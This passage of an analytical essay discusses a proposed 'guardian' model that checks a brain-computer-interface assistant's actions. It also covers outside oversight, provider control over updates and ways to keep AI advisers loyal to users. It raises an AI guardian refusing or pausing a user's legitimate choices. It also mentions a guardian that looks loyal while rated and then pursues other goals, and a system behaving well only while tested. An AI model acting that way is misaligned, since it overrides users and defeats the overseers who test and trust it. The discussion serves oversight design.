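1. Developers turn each duty into rules. Confidentiality, for example, might become encryption by default and a ban on sending brain data outside approved parts of the system.
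2. The main model decodes the user's brain signals and proposes an action.
3. A separate "guardian" model checks every proposed action or transfer of data against the rules, and blocks or redirects those that break them.
4. The software runs in a restricted environment, so that it can't send data out without authorisation even if the main model misbehaves. The restrictions extend to the computer chips, since a compromised component could steal data or bias the results.

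Bhattacharjee and colleagues imagine a paralysed man with a robotic arm. His brain starts preparing a movement before he is aware of wanting to reach for something. The guardian would let the system use this early activity to make the arm more responsive, but not to start moving it. The system would also regularly compare its predictions with what he then did, and if the two increasingly differed, it would give more weight to his deliberate commands.

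Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would rate the guardian's decisions in simulated cases, and training would reinforce the ones they approved. The guardian would also learn from how doctors and lawyers handle confidential information, by inferring the principles behind their decisions. Written rules would serve as a check on what it learned in both ways. Testers would then try to trick it, for example by posing as the user and asking for the raw recordings. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that nothing can bypass a few simple rules, such as never sharing raw recordings.

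Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that this training might fail because the guardian could learn to look loyal while experts are rating it and then pursue something else. The guardian might also refuse too much. If a user wants to give her brain data to a research project that the guardian distrusts, blocking her would override her choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the guardian should warn her instead, and pause the transfer only if she seems confused or under pressure. That is sensible for medical data, but a company could misuse the power to pause by having the guardian delay a user who tries to cancel her subscription, supposedly for her own good.

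### Who controls the guardian?

The provider would probably train the guardian, write its rules and install its updates. If the provider wanted to favour a sponsor, it could change the guardian as easily as the main model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that technical safeguards "operate within parameters set by their developers" and that a company under financial pressure can modify them.

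They reply with four further layers of protection:

- Independent boards, with experts in neuroscience and AI, would review the system regularly. Standard tests would check whether it puts users first, and continuous monitoring would look for slow changes, such as interpretations of brain signals that happen to increase use of the device.
- Legislators would make any business that handles neural data a fiduciary. It could not use the data against its customers' interests, and would have to explain important decisions to customers or regulators.
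- Companies would set up committees to review products before release, or adopt a legal form that lets directors weigh users' interests against profit. A separate trust could hold the brain data.
- Countries would coordinate their rules, so that companies could not simply move to the most lenient one.

The first two layers answer the objection best, because they give outsiders some power over the company. The corporate layer is weaker. In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argued against a similar plan for online platforms because directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. The alternative legal form allows directors to consider other people's interests, but it doesn't require them to put users first. OpenAI adopted such a form in 2025 and began showing ads a few months later.

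Even a good review board can approve only the version it sees. The provider could later replace that version, by accident or on purpose, as xAI apparently did when old instructions for Grok came back into use. To prevent this, the device could accept an update to the guardian only if both the provider and the board had signed it electronically. This would slow urgent security fixes, and the board would need staff who could understand the code.

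A guardian that checks one action at a time would also miss a slight slant. Suppose the assistant recommends a sponsor's bank 55 percent of the time, when a fair one would recommend it half the time. Each recommendation is defensible, so the guardian would have nothing to block. Detecting the slant as reliably as the auditor in the earlier example would take about 780 answers. A guardian that saw one such question a week from a single user would need 15 years to collect them. Continuous monitoring could pool answers from many users and find the slant in an afternoon, but whoever did the monitoring would have to see many private conversations.

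The proposed law would apply only to businesses that handle neural data, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary chatbot. The idea could easily be extended, since it builds on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's argument that companies holding sensitive personal data should owe their users similar duties. Under such a duty, the mortgage assistant's provider could not secretly take the lender's money. The duty is harder to apply to politics, because people disagree about which party serves a voter's interests. A loyal assistant could at most set out the options fairly and disclose any side it has taken.

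### Which power each measure removes

Most of the proposed measures affect only one of a provider's three powers.

| Measure | Observing | Shaping | Withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the system prompt | No effect | Exposes written instructions, but not training | No effect |
| Independent testing | No effect | Can expose a consistent slant | No effect |
| Separating advertising from advice | Little effect | Removes one motive | No effect |
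| A guardian with outside oversight | Limits what leaves the system | Blocks disloyal acts that it can recognise | No effect |
| An open-weight model on the user's own computer | Removes it | Prevents later changes, but not the original leanings | Removes it |

Publishing the system prompt takes almost no effort, and it helped outsiders explain Grok's behaviour in July 2025. It would work better if a regulator could confirm that the provider was using the published prompt.

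Independent testing is the only measure in the table that could catch a slant regardless of its cause. Erler and Müller suggest a voluntary certificate for AI advisers, like the qualifications that human advisers hold, and want every recommendation to come with a detailed justification. The certificate would be useful if the tests were repeated often, since a provider can change its assistant after passing. Justifications help less, because an assistant can give three good reasons for one bank without mentioning the other. A system may also behave well only while somebody is testing it, which the Commission lists in its guidelines as an example of a deceptive technique. Testers would therefore need accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, and a legal right to test with them. The EU's new powers to demand documents and access to models could supply the evidence that outside testers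 lack.

OpenAI already separates advertising from advice inside the company, but its software still reads conversations to choose the ads. A stricter rule would forbid an assistant's provider from taking money from anyone whose products the assistant recommends. Britain similarly banned investment advisers from taking commission on new sales at the end of 2012. Advisers then had to charge customers directly, and some people with small savings found the fees too high. A ban for assistants could also leave some people unable to afford them, since ads help pay for the free versions. It also wouldn't stop a provider's owner from using the assistant to promote their political views.

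If the woman with the mortgage ran an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) on her own computer, no company could see her questions, change the model or take it away. The model would also be much easier to test, because testers could ask an exact copy thousands of questions, and the results would remain valid for as long as she kept it.

Her computer's memory limits which models she can run, so she would probably have to accept a weaker assistant. Compressed to half a byte per number, a model with 30 billion numbers needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has, while one with a trillion needs about 500. She would also have to install improvements herself and get current mortgage rates from a search engine or comparison site, which could favour a lender too. If the developer trained the model to favour one party, her copy would also favour it. The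 AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its requirements, but not from its ban on manipulation, so the developer would still be responsible in Europe. However, no regulator could recall copies already downloaded, so each user would have to decide whether to replace their own.
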